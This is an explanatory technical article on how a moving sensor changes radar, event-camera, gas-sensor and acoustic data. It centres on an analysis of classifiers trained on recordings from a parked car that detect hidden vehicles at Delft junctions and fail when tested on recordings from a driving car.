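| Driving at 15 km/h | Wall at 70° to the direction of travel | 0.7 kHz |
| Driving at 15 km/h | Pedestrian ahead, walking towards the radar | 2.9 kHz |

A classifier trained with a parked radar could learn that anything with a Doppler shift is a road user. When the radar is on a moving car, nearly everything has a Doppler shift. The wall at 70° has the same shift as the pedestrian in the parked recording. Zhu, Ravindran and colleagues (2025) report in *Redefining Radar Segmentation* that almost 97% of radar detections come from static objects, so this rule would be wrong about most of what the radar detects.

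The cosine also makes the Doppler shift change while an object passes. *Reliable Traffic Monitoring Using Low-Cost Doppler Radar Units* (2025) describes this for a radar beside a road. As a vehicle approaches at constant speed, the angle grows towards 90° and the measured shift falls towards zero. For a radar on a car, the shifts of all static objects form a curve when plotted against angle, because they depend only on the angle and the car's own motion.

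An engineer who knows how the sensor is moving can subtract the curve. For the pedestrian ahead of the driving car, subtracting 2.1 kHz from 2.9 kHz leaves the value for a parked radar, which is about 0.7 kHz when calculated from the unrounded figures. In *Radar-based Feature Design and Multiclass Classification for Road User Recognition*, Scheiner, Appenrodt and colleagues (2019) applied such a correction before they grouped the detections into objects and sorted them into classes such as cars, pedestrians and bicycles.

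The correction depends on measuring the angle accurately. At 70° to the direction of travel, an angle error of 3° leaves a false speed of about 0.2 m/s if the car drives at 15 km/h, and 0.7 m/s, or half of walking speed, at 50 km/h. Scheiner and colleagues' radars could separate speeds 0.12 m/s apart but had an angular resolution of only 3.2° to 12.3°, so angle is the more likely source of error.

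Sound also has a Doppler shift, but it is much less disruptive. A microphone moving towards a stationary source receives frequencies about 1.2% higher at 15 km/h and about 4% higher at 50 km/h. This shift is hard to notice in a broad rumble, but a classifier that depends on narrow tones might miss them. In *AcousticBEV*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded traffic with 32 microphones on a car at 0, 10, 30 and 50 km/h. They gave their neural network the car's speed as an extra input because speed affects both the Doppler shift and how much wind and tyre noise masks other vehicles.

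### Event cameras and background edges

An event camera does not take pictures at fixed intervals. Each pixel works independently and outputs a signal, called an event, when its brightness has changed by a set proportion. The event consists of the pixel's position, the time and the polarity, which is positive if the pixel became brighter and negative if it became darker. Gallego, Delbrück and colleagues (2019), in *Event-based Vision*, give an approximate formula for the change at a pixel in constant light:

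ΔL ≈ −∇L · v Δt

L is the logarithm of the brightness, and its gradient ∇L is a vector that points towards the brighter side of an edge and is longer for a sharper edge. The pattern moves across the image at velocity v, and Δt is a short time. The pixel outputs an event when ΔL, the change in L, reaches a positive or negative threshold, which corresponds to a brightness change of 10% to 50% in typical cameras.

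With a still camera, v is zero for the whole background, so in steady light almost all events come from moving objects, apart from some sensor noise. When the camera moves, v is no longer zero for the background, and its edges cause events too. *Independent Motion Detection with Event-driven Cameras* (Vasco, Glover and colleagues, 2017) describes tracking with a stationary event camera as almost trivial, because the sensor has already separated the target from the background. Their cameras were in the head of a humanoid robot, and this separation was lost once the head moved.

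As an invented example, suppose a target has edges with a total length of 200 pixels and the background has 4,000 pixels of edges. One side of every edge is twice as bright as the other, and the threshold is 0.15 on the logarithmic scale. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so each pixel that an edge crosses outputs four events. If the target moves at right angles to its edges at 200 pixels a second, a still camera outputs 200 × 200 × 4 = 160,000 events a second, all from the target. If the camera moves so that everything crosses the image at this speed, it outputs 3.4 million events a second, and fewer than 5% come from the target.

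A classifier can in principle still find the target among these events, but in practice background events interfere. Clerico, Snyder and colleagues (2024), in *Retina-Inspired Object Motion Segmentation for Event-Cameras*, tried to separate target from background by comparing activity in a small area with activity around it. Their method worked well when the two produced similar numbers of events. When background events were far more numerous, it found only parts of objects or confused them with the background. A camera can also produce more events than its connection can carry, which distorts their timing. The slowest readout that Gallego and colleagues list handles 2 million events a second, less than the 3.4 million in the example.

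The direction of motion also matters, because the dot product in the formula is largest when an edge moves perpendicular to its length and zero when it moves along its length. A camera that pans horizontally past a doorway records the two vertical sides but not the top edge, which it can record only by moving in another direction. *Event-based Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2023) likewise describes edges parallel to the motion as invisible in event data.

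Reversing the motion reverses the polarity. When a dark car crosses a bright wall from left to right, the pixels at its right-hand edge darken and those at its left-hand edge brighten. When it drives backwards, the signs swap. A classifier trained on traffic in one direction might treat polarity as part of the car's shape, so Gallego and colleagues recommend that training data for object recognition include several directions of motion.

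Features that describe shape in ordinary images can also depend on motion in event data. In *Static in Frames, Dynamic in Events*, Araghi, van Gemert and Tomen (2026) studied numbers that programs use to detect corners. In event data, these numbers also carried information about the direction in which the corner was moving. This is useful for estimating motion, but an engineer can't assume that a feature that is invariant in ordinary images is also invariant in event data.

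Part of the change is reversible. If a point on an edge starts at x₀ and crosses the image at a constant velocity v, its events lie at x = x₀ + vt. Subtracting vt brings them all back to x₀. Zhu, Wang and Daniilidis (2019), in *Motion Equivariant Networks for Event Cameras with the Temporal Normalization Transform*, found a version that does not require knowing v. They divided each position by its time:

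x ÷ t = x₀ ÷ t + v

A different velocity now only adds a constant to every position, which shifts the whole pattern sideways. Common image networks handle such shifts well. The calculation assumes a constant velocity during the recording, and it can't separate a target from the background if both move in the same way. In Vasco and colleagues' recordings, an object that stopped while the robot's head was moving became indistinguishable from the background.

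### Slow sensors

Many gas sensors detect a gas through chemical reactions on a heated metal-oxide surface, and these take time. A simple model of the response is

response after t seconds = final response × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

A sensor's time constant τ is the time it takes to reach 63% of its final response. Suppose τ is 10 seconds and a robot carries the sensor through a gas plume one metre wide. At 0.1 m/s, the crossing takes 10 seconds and the sensor reaches 63%. At 0.4 m/s, the crossing takes 2.5 seconds and the sensor reaches only 22%. The robot gets the same reading at the higher speed as it would at the lower speed in gas about a third as concentrated.

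Speed may also make one gas resemble another. An electronic nose identifies a gas by the pattern of responses across several sensors. Suppose two sensors have the same final response to a gas but time constants of 5 and 20 seconds. After a long stationary exposure, the ratio of the faster sensor's reading to the slower one's is 1. At the end of the crossing, it is 2.2 at 0.1 m/s and 3.3 at 0.4 m/s. If a ratio of 3 is typical of some other gas in the stationary data, the classifier will probably name the wrong gas.

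For this reason, Loutfi, Coradeschi and colleagues did not train on final responses in *Gas Distribution Mapping of Multiple Odour Sources using a Mobile Robot*. Conventional sampling with a stationary nose takes two to five minutes and includes the final response and the recovery. On a moving robot the sensors are nearly always in transition, so the group held the nose about 20 cm from each source for 20 to 30 seconds and trained the classifier on the changing part of the signal. The nose was stationary for these recordings too, but the data were more like what the robot would record.

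An engineer can also try to undo the delay. If the simple model holds and c is the response that the sensor would eventually reach at the current concentration, then

c = r + τ × (rate of change of r)

The change is reversible in principle, but sensor noise makes the result much less useful. Loutfi and colleagues took 1.25 readings a second. At this rate and with τ = 10 seconds, a random error of 1% of full scale in each reading becomes an error of about 18% in c.

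Real sensors also recover more slowly than they respond. *The Multi-Chamber Electronic Nose* (Gonzalez-Jimenez, Monroy and Blanco, 2011) reports that the signal from a sensor exposed to acetone took three to four seconds to rise and about 35 seconds to decay. A robot that passes a weak source and then a strong one will probably detect both, but if it passes the strong one first, the slow decay can hide the weak one.

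Suppose the decay has a time constant of 10 seconds. Ten seconds after the robot leaves the strong source, the reading is still at 37% of its peak. If the robot now enters gas a tenth as concentrated, the reading keeps falling, but by 2.7% of the peak per second instead of the 3.7% it would fall in clean air. This small difference in slope is the only sign of the second source, and noise can easily hide it. Robot builders have therefore often limited the speed to a few centimetres a second. At 5 cm/s, the sensor in the first example would reach 86% of its final response.

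### Viewpoint, distance and blur

Driving changes the direction from which a sound arrives. Suppose a sound reaches the car from a fixed point 8 m ahead and 5 m to the left, which is 32° left of straight ahead. After one second at 15 km/h, the point is 3.8 m ahead and its direction is 52° to the left. Schulz and colleagues' classifier divided the half-circle in front of the car into 30 sectors of 6° each, so this sound would move across more than three sectors during a one-second clip, whereas it would stay in the same sector if the car were parked.

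The group found that the changing viewpoint made the predictions alternate between classes as the Prius approached the junction. They suggested adding the car's position as an input and collecting recordings from more positions. If the distance to a source is known, an engineer can use ordinary geometry to reverse the change of direction. Reflections are harder to correct for, because the point on the wall from which the sound seems to come also moves, and a wall may hide one source while it exposes another.

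Distance affects loudness. In the open, the level from a small source changes by

20 × log₁₀(old distance ÷ new distance)

decibels. Driving from 20 m to 10 m away from a noisy ventilator adds 6 dB, almost exactly what the target vehicle added in the parked example. A classifier that relies on loudness could mistake the car's own approach to a harmless source for the arrival of a vehicle.

In a camera image, an object's height in pixels is the focal length in pixels times the object's real height, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall is 85 pixels high at 20 m and 170 pixels high at 10 m. Software can shrink the larger image to match the smaller one, but enlarging the smaller one does not restore detail too fine for its pixels to record. A moving car's camera can record more of that detail as the car gets closer.

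Blur occurs when the image moves during the exposure. For a camera that faces sideways,

blur in pixels = focal length in pixels × speed × exposure time ÷ distance

At 15 km/h, with the same focal length, an exposure of 10 milliseconds and an object 10 m away, the blur is about 4 pixels. Rotating the camera at 30° a second blurs the image by about 5 pixels in the same exposure, whatever the distance. Event cameras avoid most of this blur because their pixels do not share an exposure time.

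A blur of 4 pixels replaces each pixel's brightness with the average over a strip 4 pixels long. Broad shapes survive, and software given the length and direction of the blur can sharpen them, though this also amplifies noise. Fine patterns may be lost. If a fence has alternating black and white bars, each 2 pixels wide in the image, every 4-pixel strip across the bars contains equal amounts of both colours. The fence therefore appears uniformly grey, and no software can distinguish it from a grey wall.

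## A network trained in a parked car and tested in a moving one

Physics explains how motion changes a recording, but the resulting loss in a classifier's performance also depends on which cues the classifier uses. Mattar measured this loss for one microphone and one type of neural network in a thesis finished in November 2020. The test is unusually direct because the car, microphone and junctions were the same in the parked and moving conditions. Mattar also trained the network on driving recordings, which provides a baseline for performance on moving data.

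### What the recordings contain

OVAD consists of 411 recordings from the parked Prius and 292 from the driving one, all from T-junctions with blind corners in Delft. A vehicle approaches in 212 of the parked recordings and 148 of the driving ones. The crossing street is empty in the others. Each junction has 60 to 98 parked recordings but only 28 to 75 driving ones.

For the driving recordings, the Prius set off from a standstill, reached about 15 km/h and stopped at the junction. Schulz and colleagues staged drives with and without another vehicle in arbitrary order, so that sounds such as construction noise would not occur with only one label. Schulz, Kini Mattar and colleagues (2024) released the recordings publicly as *OVAD*.

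The roof of the Prius carried 56 microphones. Mattar used only one of them, because a single microphone is much easier to build into a car, and cut the recordings into one-second clips. Each recording with a vehicle supplied a "hidden" clip and an "in view" clip, and each empty recording supplied one clip. The moments differ between the two conditions:

| Clip | Parked Prius | Driving Prius |
|---|---|---|
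| Hidden vehicle | The last second before the other car comes into view | From 0.5 s before to 0.5 s after the Prius passes its old parking position |
| Vehicle in view | From 0.5 to 1.5 s after the other car comes into view | From 0.5 to 1.5 s after the Prius passes that position |
| Empty | One second, ending 3 s before the end of the recording | Same moment as for a hidden vehicle |

There are 623 parked clips (212 hidden, 212 in view, 199 empty) and 440 driving clips (148 hidden, 148 in view, 144 empty). The network only had to choose between "vehicle" and "no vehicle", so hidden and in-view cars share a label. Half of the "vehicle" clips test whether it recognises a car that is nominally already in view, which is easier than recognising one behind a corner.

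Hidden clips from the parked recordings are timed to the other car and always end when it is about to appear. The driving clips are timed to the Prius instead, so the other car may still be further down the street and sound fainter when a clip ends. This probably makes some driving clips labelled "vehicle" harder to classify, even without ego-noise.

### Turning a clip into a log-mel spectrogram

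The network's input is a log-mel spectrogram, a grid of numbers that gives the strength of the sound in each frequency band at each moment. Mattar calculated it in four steps.

A program cuts the clip into 40-millisecond frames, each overlapping half of the one before, which makes about 50 frames per second. It multiplies each frame by a bell-shaped curve that fades out the edges, because abrupt edges would add frequencies that are not in the sound. A Fourier transform then calculates the strength of each frequency in the frame. Finally, 128 filters combine neighbouring frequencies into bands, and the program takes the logarithm of each band's strength.

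The bands are equally spaced on the mel scale, which imitates human perception of pitch:

mel = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f ÷ 700)

where f is the frequency in hertz. The step from 100 to 200 Hz is 133 mels, while the step from 10,000 to 10,100 Hz is only about 10. The spectrogram therefore has much finer detail at low frequencies. Mattar's bands covered everything up to 24,000 Hz, with the lowest bands about 20 Hz apart and the highest more than 600 Hz apart.

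The logarithm turns a change of volume into a constant added to every number in the grid. That constant stays in the input, so the network can still use loudness as a cue. Vehicle noise also raises the value of a loud band less than that of a quiet one, as in the decibel example in the previous section.

### How the network classifies a spectrogram

Mattar used a convolutional recurrent neural network, a common design for recognising sounds. Its convolutional layers detect small patterns in the spectrogram, and its recurrent layers track how these patterns change over time.

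1. Sixteen filters slide over the spectrogram. At each position a filter covers five frequency bands and five frames, multiplies the 25 numbers by adjustable weights and adds them up. The network sets negative results to zero, rescales the rest and keeps only the largest value in every four neighbouring bands. This reduces 128 bands to 32.
2. A second set of sixteen filters does the same with the output of step 1 and keeps the larger value of every two neighbouring bands. There are now 16 bands for each of 16 filters, or 256 numbers per frame.
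3. Three recurrent layers process the frames in order. At each frame they combine the new numbers with a running summary of the earlier frames. They use no later frames, since a car has to react before it has heard what comes next.
4. The last layer outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 for each frame. A frame with a confidence of at least 0.5 counts as "vehicle", and the majority of the frames decides the label of the clip.

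Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. If the input contains no useful cue, the network minimizes cross-entropy by always giving "vehicle" a probability equal to the share of vehicle clips in the training set. For the parked clips this share is 424 ÷ 623 = 0.68, which is above 0.5, so a network that has learned only this share labels every clip "vehicle".

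Mattar tried 72 versions of the network, varying the number of layers, the pooling of the bands and the dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The version that did best on the driving clips ranked 62nd on the parked clips. Mattar chose a compromise that ranked third on the parked clips and fifth on the driving clips.

### Results in both directions

For tests within one condition, Mattar divided the clips into ten parts, trained the network on eight, used the ninth to choose the best stage of training, and tested on the tenth. Mattar did this ten times, using a different part for testing each time, so that every clip was tested once. For the transfer tests, Mattar trained three networks on clips from one condition, each with a different random split into training and validation clips, and tested all three on every clip from the other condition.

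The counts below for the transfer tests pool the three networks' answers, and those for the driving baseline sum the ten rounds. Mattar gives no counts for training and testing on parked clips.

| Training | Test | Vehicles recognised | Vehicles missed | False alarms | Empty clips recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | Parked | – | – | – | – | 0.869 |
| Driving | Driving | 225 | 71 | 58 | 86 | 0.680 |
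| Parked | Driving | 887 | 1 | 430 | 2 | 0.502 |
| Driving | Parked | 399 | 873 | 18 | 579 | 0.642 |

The networks trained on parked clips labelled almost every driving clip "vehicle". They recognised 887 of 888 vehicles but only 2 of 432 empty clips, so their balanced accuracy is

½ × (887 ÷ 888 + 2 ÷ 432) = ½ × (0.999 + 0.005) = 0.502

Plain accuracy hides this failure. After training on 623 clips, the networks gave 889 correct answers out of 1,320, or 67%, and the networks trained on driving clips reached only 71%. But a program that always outputs "vehicle" would have given 888 correct answers, only one fewer than the first group.

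The driving baseline networks recognised 76% of the vehicles and 60% of the empty clips. The networks trained in a parked car missed almost no vehicles, so their lower score comes entirely from false alarms. In a car, they would have given a warning at almost every junction.

The confusion matrix can't show whether the networks trained in the parked car could still tell driving clips with a vehicle from empty ones. For example, a network might give every empty clip a confidence of 0.8 and every clip with a vehicle 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, it would label them all "vehicle" and score 0.5, but with a threshold of 0.9 it would make no errors. Mattar did not report the networks' confidences or their scores at other thresholds. The result of 0.502 therefore applies to the network as it would have been used, with its threshold unchanged, and a different threshold might have recovered some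 accuracy.

In the reverse test, networks trained on driving clips and tested on parked ones made the opposite error, recognising 97% of the empty clips but only 31% of the vehicles. Their balanced accuracy of 0.642 is well below the 0.869 for training on parked clips, but clearly above chance. Plain accuracy would rank the two transfer tests in the wrong order, because it is 52% for the reverse test and 67% for the networks that almost always output "vehicle".

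### How much of the loss comes from the shift

The fall from 0.869 to 0.502 can be split with the baseline, as in the first section:

0.869 − 0.502 = (0.869 − 0.680) + (0.680 − 0.502) = 0.189 + 0.178

About half of the drop in performance remains when the network trains on driving clips, and the other half appears only when it trains on parked clips. Networks trained on parked clips scored close to 0.5 on driving clips, which is chance, so by this measure they had none of the skill that networks trained on driving clips showed.

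These figures are approximate. The driving baseline trained on about 350 clips per round, while the parked networks had 623 for training and validation together. With as many driving clips, the baseline would probably have been higher, and so would the share attributed to the shift. The choice of network also matters, since the version that did best on driving clips reached 0.707 instead of 0.680. On the other hand, the baseline networks trained and tested on clips from the same series of drives, so they may have benefited from background noise that the parked recordings lacked.

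Chance also affects the scores. The baseline's scores ranged from 0.493 to 0.800 over ten rounds, because each round tested only about 44 clips, of which 14 or 15 were empty. Mattar found that repeating the procedure with the same settings could change the average considerably, and fixed the random starting values to compare the versions fairly. A difference of 0.01 between the two halves of the split is therefore too small to interpret.

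The average also combines two quite different situations. At two of the junctions, walls enclose the whole crossing. At the other three, they mainly line the street from which the Prius emerges. Mattar repeated the tests for each group:

| Junctions | Parked to parked | Driving to driving | Parked to driving | Loss that remains with driving data | Further loss from the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
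| All five | 0.869 | 0.680 | 0.502 | 0.189 | 0.178 |
| Two enclosed | 0.829 | 0.756 | 0.539 | 0.073 | 0.217 |
| Three more open | 0.836 | 0.572 | 0.500 | 0.264 | 0.072 |

At the enclosed junctions, three quarters of the loss comes from the shift. The driving recordings contained enough information for a score of 0.756, but the network did not learn how to use it from the parked clips. At the three more open junctions, the network did little better than chance even after training on driving clips, so the shift could barely lower its score. These junctions supply nearly two thirds of the driving clips and lower the overall baseline.

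One of the enclosed junctions, Kwekerij, gave the best transfer result. Networks trained only on its parked clips scored 0.620 on its driving clips, compared with 0.638 for networks trained and tested on the driving clips. The shift seems to have barely lowered the score there, but Kwekerij has only 43 driving clips. Thirteen of those are empty, and the three networks recognised an average of six of the empty ones. The small number of clips alone gives the 0.620 a standard error of about 0.08, so the score is only one and a half standard errors above chance, and it is also the highest of five such tests.

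At the other enclosed junction, which has 113 driving clips, the transfer score was 0.516 and the baseline was 0.658. At the three less enclosed junctions, transfer scores were between 0.496 and 0.500. The Kwekerij result is a reason to repeat the test with more drives, but it is not yet good evidence that a network trained on parked clips can work in a moving car.

### Hidden vehicles and vehicles in view

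The scores above combine hidden vehicles with vehicles in view. Mattar removed one kind of vehicle clip at a time from the training and validation sets to find out which clips the networks learned from. Mattar still trained and tested each network within a single condition.

| Vehicle clips used in training | Parked clips | Driving clips |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden and in view | 0.869 | 0.680 |
| Hidden only | 0.855 | 0.528 |
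| In view only | 0.827 | 0.743 |

For the parked Prius, leaving out every clip with a vehicle in view lowered the score by little more than 0.01, so the sound of a car hidden behind a corner must contain clear cues. For the driving Prius, networks trained on hidden and empty clips did hardly better than chance. Mattar concluded that the network could barely distinguish these two kinds of driving clip, probably because the Prius's own noise masks the other car.

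Driving clips with a hidden vehicle even seem to have made training worse, as the score rose from 0.680 to 0.743 without them. They probably teach the network to output "vehicle" for sounds that are almost indistinguishable from those of an empty street. A network that recognised every car in view, missed every hidden one and never gave a false alarm would score ½ × (0.5 + 1) = 0.75 on the full set of clips, so a network could score 0.743 without detecting any hidden vehicles.

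With 0.743 as the baseline instead, the difficulty of the driving clips accounts for 0.126 of the loss and the shift for 0.241, or two thirds. But this baseline mostly measures recognition of cars that a camera could also detect.

For hidden vehicles alone, the shift lowered balanced accuracy very little, because even training on hidden driving clips gave only 0.528. The parked networks labelled at least 443 of the 444 pooled hidden clips "vehicle", along with 430 of the 432 empty ones, so their balanced accuracy on this task is also 0.50. To warn of hidden cars while driving, this single-microphone system would have needed clearer recordings or many more of them, not just a fix for the shift.

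Mattar also moved a one-second window through each recording in steps of 0.1 seconds and recorded the network's confidence at each step. For the parked Prius, the average confidence rose above 0.5 about 1.4 seconds before the other car came into view. For the driving Prius, even the network trained on driving clips gave similar average confidences whether or not a vehicle was coming, until the Prius passed the spot where it had been parked. Within the next half second, the confidence rose clearly above 0.5 if a vehicle was coming. The Prius was still several metres from the junction at that point, so Mattar saw a hint of early detection but did not consider it robust enough for traffic safety.

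### Did the networks classify ego-noise as a vehicle?

Mattar proposed that the networks trained in the parked car classified the Prius's own noise as an approaching car. More sound in the parked clips usually means that a vehicle is near, but the driving clips always have more sound, so the networks always output "vehicle".

The reverse test fits this explanation. The networks trained on driving clips labeled 78% of all parked clips "no vehicle", and in the decibel example, loudness alone produced the same pair of opposite errors.

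The confidence curves also provide some support. In driving recordings without another vehicle, average confidence rose gradually as the Prius approached its old parking position, then fell quickly. This resembles the motion of the Prius, which accelerated from a standstill and stopped at the junction, so even networks trained on driving clips seem to have been slightly sensitive to ego-noise. The effect should be much larger for a network trained in a parked car and tested on a driving recording, but Mattar shows no such curve for that case.

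Van Laar's earlier test results are harder to reconcile with the explanation. The ego-noise came from the same model of car, yet the classifiers he trained in a parked car tended to err by predicting "no vehicle".

Another possible cause is the mix of labels in training. When a clip contains no familiar cue, a classifier may output whichever label was more common in its training set. In van Laar's parked-car data, 79% of the clips contained no vehicle, and his classifiers mostly predicted "no vehicle". In Mattar's parked data, 68% contained a vehicle, and the networks predicted "vehicle".

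Further tests support the same conclusion. Van Laar also trained four classifiers on AudioSet, Google's collection of sounds from online videos, using a subset in which 67% of the clips contained vehicles. Three of them labelled between 82% and 92% of the driving clips "vehicle". They labelled a similar share of the parked-car clips "vehicle", so motion was not the reason. Mattar trained networks on driving clips from two of the more open junctions and tested them on driving clips from the third. The networks labelled every clip from one junction "vehicle", although their training clips had included ego-noise.

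But a default to the more common label can't explain the results of Mattar's reverse test. Vehicles made up 67% of the driving clips used for training, yet the networks mostly output "no vehicle" for parked clips. Neither loudness nor the mix of labels accounts for all of the errors by itself. Perhaps the classifiers relied on loudness where it had been a useful cue in training, and defaulted to the more common label where they had found no useful cue. The two studies also used different features, so the same noise could affect their classifiers differently. Van Laar averaged 35 summary measures over each clip, while Mattar's network received the full spectrogram.

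Ego-noise also masks the sound of the other car. Masking explains why networks trained on hidden driving clips scored only 0.528, but not why the networks trained in a parked car output "vehicle" instead of "no vehicle". If masking were the only effect, a classifier that relied on the sound of the other car would not detect it and should output "no vehicle". The false alarms therefore mean that either something in the driving clips raised the networks' confidence that a vehicle was present, or the networks leaned towards "vehicle" by default.

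### What else differed between parking and driving

The Prius's combustion engine, which starts by itself when the battery needs charging, ran in about 70% of the drives but in less than a fifth of the parked recordings. A network could therefore fail on the driving clips because of the engine rather than the motion.

The engine is unlikely to be the whole cause. It ran in roughly 80 of the parked recordings, so the training data included engine noise, even if it was uncommon. The engine was also off in about 30% of the drives. If these were spread evenly, about 43 of the 144 empty driving clips had no engine noise, accounting for about 130 of the 432 pooled answers. A network that failed only because of the engine should have recognised most of these clips, but the three networks together recognised two. Unless the engine ran in almost every empty drive, tyre noise, wind or some other difference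 was enough to cause a false alarm without it.

No test in the thesis separates the effect of engine noise from that of motion. That would require scores for parked and driving clips, each with the engine on and off. If parked clips with the engine on gave as many false alarms as the drives, engine noise would be the most likely cause after all.

The microphone's position also changed. At 15 km/h the Prius covers about four metres during a one-second clip, and the "in view" clips begin about two metres beyond the parking position. Parked recordings at several distances from the junction would show how much of the loss comes from position alone, but the group parked at about the same distance each time.

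The same Škoda Fabia was the approaching vehicle in all the driving recordings and most of the parked ones, so an unfamiliar target can't explain why the networks trained in the parked car failed in the moving one. But relying on one approaching car does limit what the driving baseline shows, because a network that scores 0.680 on the Škoda might do worse on a lorry or a quiet electric car. Mattar expected little difference, reasoning that tyres make most of a car's noise above 20 km/h, but had too few other vehicles to check.

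The driving recordings could also be used to test the effect of the car's motion, a test Mattar did not report. They begin while the Prius is standing well back from the junction, so the car, the street and the background noise are the same just before and just after it sets off. If a network trained in the parked car outputs "no vehicle" for an empty street while the Prius stands still and switches to "vehicle" as soon as it moves, the cause must be something that starts when the car sets off. Sorting these recordings by whether the engine was already running would separate the effect of the engine from that of the tyres and the wind.

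## Microphone-array tests on the same recordings, and the effect of location

Mattar's network used only one of the 56 microphones on the roof of the Prius. Schulz and colleagues used all 56, which adds information about the direction of each sound. Their classifier did much better than Mattar's on driving clips, but only when it was trained on driving clips. Tests on the same recordings also show that a classifier can fail at an unfamiliar junction even when the car is parked.

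### Why a hidden car is often heard from the opposite wall

A sound from the side reaches the nearer microphones first. If two microphones are 0.8 m apart, about the width of the Delft frame, a sound from 40° to the left travels an extra 0.8 × sin 40° = 0.51 m to the farther microphone and arrives there 1.5 milliseconds later. To find the direction, a program tries many angles. For each angle, it shifts the recordings by the delays that a sound from that angle would cause and measures how well they line up.

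Schulz and colleagues used SRP-PHAT, a version that discards the strength of each frequency and compares only the timing. Loudness, which may have misled Mattar's network, therefore has little direct influence. Ego-noise still matters, because the sound of the car's own tyres and engine also arrives from particular directions.

The group calculated the strength of the sound from each of 30 directions for each half of a one-second clip, which gives 60 numbers. The classifier, a linear support vector machine much simpler than Mattar's neural network, uses weighted sums of these numbers to choose one of four labels: hidden vehicle on the left, hidden vehicle on the right, vehicle in view, or no vehicle.

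In one recording, a car approached from the right behind a building that blocked the direct path of its sound. The sound bounced off the wall on the left, which was exposed to both the approaching car and the Prius. Just before the car appeared, the strongest sound came from about 40° to the left of the Prius. A second and a half later, with the car in view, it came from about 25° to the right.

A rule that used only the strongest direction had an accuracy of 0.64 on the parked clips with a vehicle, compared with 0.50 for always answering "in view". The linear classifier, which also used the weaker peaks, had an accuracy of 0.92 with the empty clips included.

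Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, reanalysed the parked recordings and found that the side of the strongest sound depended on the junction, not on which side the hidden car was coming from. Swapping left and right would therefore not fix the simple rule. The classifier has to learn how particular walls reflect sound, and other walls may reflect it differently.

### Separate scores for parked and driving clips

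Schulz and colleagues report the plain accuracy and a Jaccard index for each label. This index is the number of clips that correctly received the label, divided by the number that received it, should have received it, or both.

| Clips used for training and testing | Accuracy | Hidden, left | Hidden, right | In view | No vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, all junctions | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
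| Driving, all junctions | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Driving, two enclosed junctions | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Driving, three more open junctions | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Each row comes from a classifier trained and cross-validated only on that kind of clip. The 0.76 is therefore a baseline for moving data, and the drop from 0.92 does not measure transfer. The paper reports no transfer score to compare with this baseline.

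The missing score, for a classifier trained on parked recordings and tested on driving ones, should be easy to obtain. Schulz and colleagues published the calculated features with a script that takes one list of junctions for training and another for testing. They used it to train on some types of street and test on others, but never to test the change from parked to driving.

Mattar's task had only two labels, so the scores of the two studies are not directly comparable. The Jaccard index for "no vehicle" allows a rough conversion, because it equals

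empty clips recognised ÷ (all empty clips + vehicles missed)

The driving set has 143 empty clips and 298 with a vehicle, and the index is 0.65. If the classifier gave no false alarms, it must have missed 77 vehicles, and its balanced accuracy with two labels would be 0.87. If it missed no vehicles, it must have given 50 false alarms, and its balanced accuracy would be 0.83. The true value lies between these limits. Mattar's network scored 0.680 on nearly the same clips. On parked clips, the array's balanced accuracy is between 0.91 and 0.95, compared with 0.869 for the single microphone.

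The driving recordings contain more information than Mattar's baseline suggests, and this seems to hold for hidden vehicles too. Even if all 77 missed vehicles were hidden, the array's balanced accuracy on hidden and empty clips would be 0.74, compared with 0.528 for Mattar's network, which was trained on hidden and empty driving clips. The Prius's own noise masked the other car when one type of network used a single microphone, but masked it much less for the array.

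The array's weakness is the changing viewpoint. This made the predicted labels alternate when Schulz and colleagues trained a classifier on clips from 233 drives and ran it on a one-second window moved through 59 other drives. For cars coming from the right, the average prediction was correct from the moment the Prius passed the spot where it had parked earlier until half a second later. The classifier labelled many cars from the left "no vehicle" at that point.

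The group's call for training data from more positions is consistent with how it cut the driving clips. The clips all come from around the old parking position or beyond it, so even a classifier trained on them has almost no examples from further back, where a warning would be most useful.

*Acoustic Non-Line-of-Sight Vehicle Approaching and Leaving Detection* (Hao, Ning and colleagues, 2024) presents a newer neural classifier that combines directions with images of the sound's frequencies over time. It distinguished six traffic situations with 96.71% accuracy and outperformed an earlier acoustic method. But neither the paper's abstract nor Hao's description of the recordings in *Acoustic Non-line-of-sight Vehicle Detection*, which covers vehicles passing through several junctions, mentions recording from a moving car, so there is no reason to read the 96.71% as a score for a moving sensor.

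### A second analysis of the drives

Xu and Sankar, at the University of South Florida, took the classifier released by the Delft group and changed the rule for turning its scores into warnings. They tested both versions on 83 parked recordings and 59 drives that the Delft group had set aside for testing.

One of their measures is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the classifier gives a random window of sound with a hidden vehicle a higher score than a random window without a vehicle. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Because it doesn't depend on a threshold, it can show whether a classifier still ranks windows correctly when its threshold is wrong, which Mattar's confusion matrices could not.

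The other measure, false alarms per hour, is the number of times a warning starts in recordings without a vehicle, divided by their total length. The parked test set has only about six minutes of these recordings, so a single false alarm raises the rate by almost ten per hour.

The calibrated rule requires the score to stay high over several windows. Xu and Sankar chose its threshold using separate recordings, so that at most 2% of the windows without a vehicle would trigger it.

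| | Parked recordings | Drives |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all windows | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Released classifier: vehicles detected | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Released classifier: false alarms per hour | 350 | about 1,660 |
| Calibrated rule: vehicles detected | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Calibrated rule: false alarms per hour | 107 | not reported |

The detection rate of 0.97 means little because, at 1,660 false alarms an hour, a new warning starts about every two seconds. If the warnings came at random, 90% of all five-second stretches would contain at least one. At the parked rate of 350 an hour, 38% would, so chance can't explain the perfect detection in the parked recordings.

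The AUROC of 0.56 shows that a different threshold would not have fixed the classifier. However, the 0.70 for parked recordings includes windows in which the other car was far away. In the last second before the car appeared, the parked AUROC was 0.92. Xu and Sankar give no such breakdown for the drives, so the drop in AUROC in that last second, when the decision matters most, is unknown.

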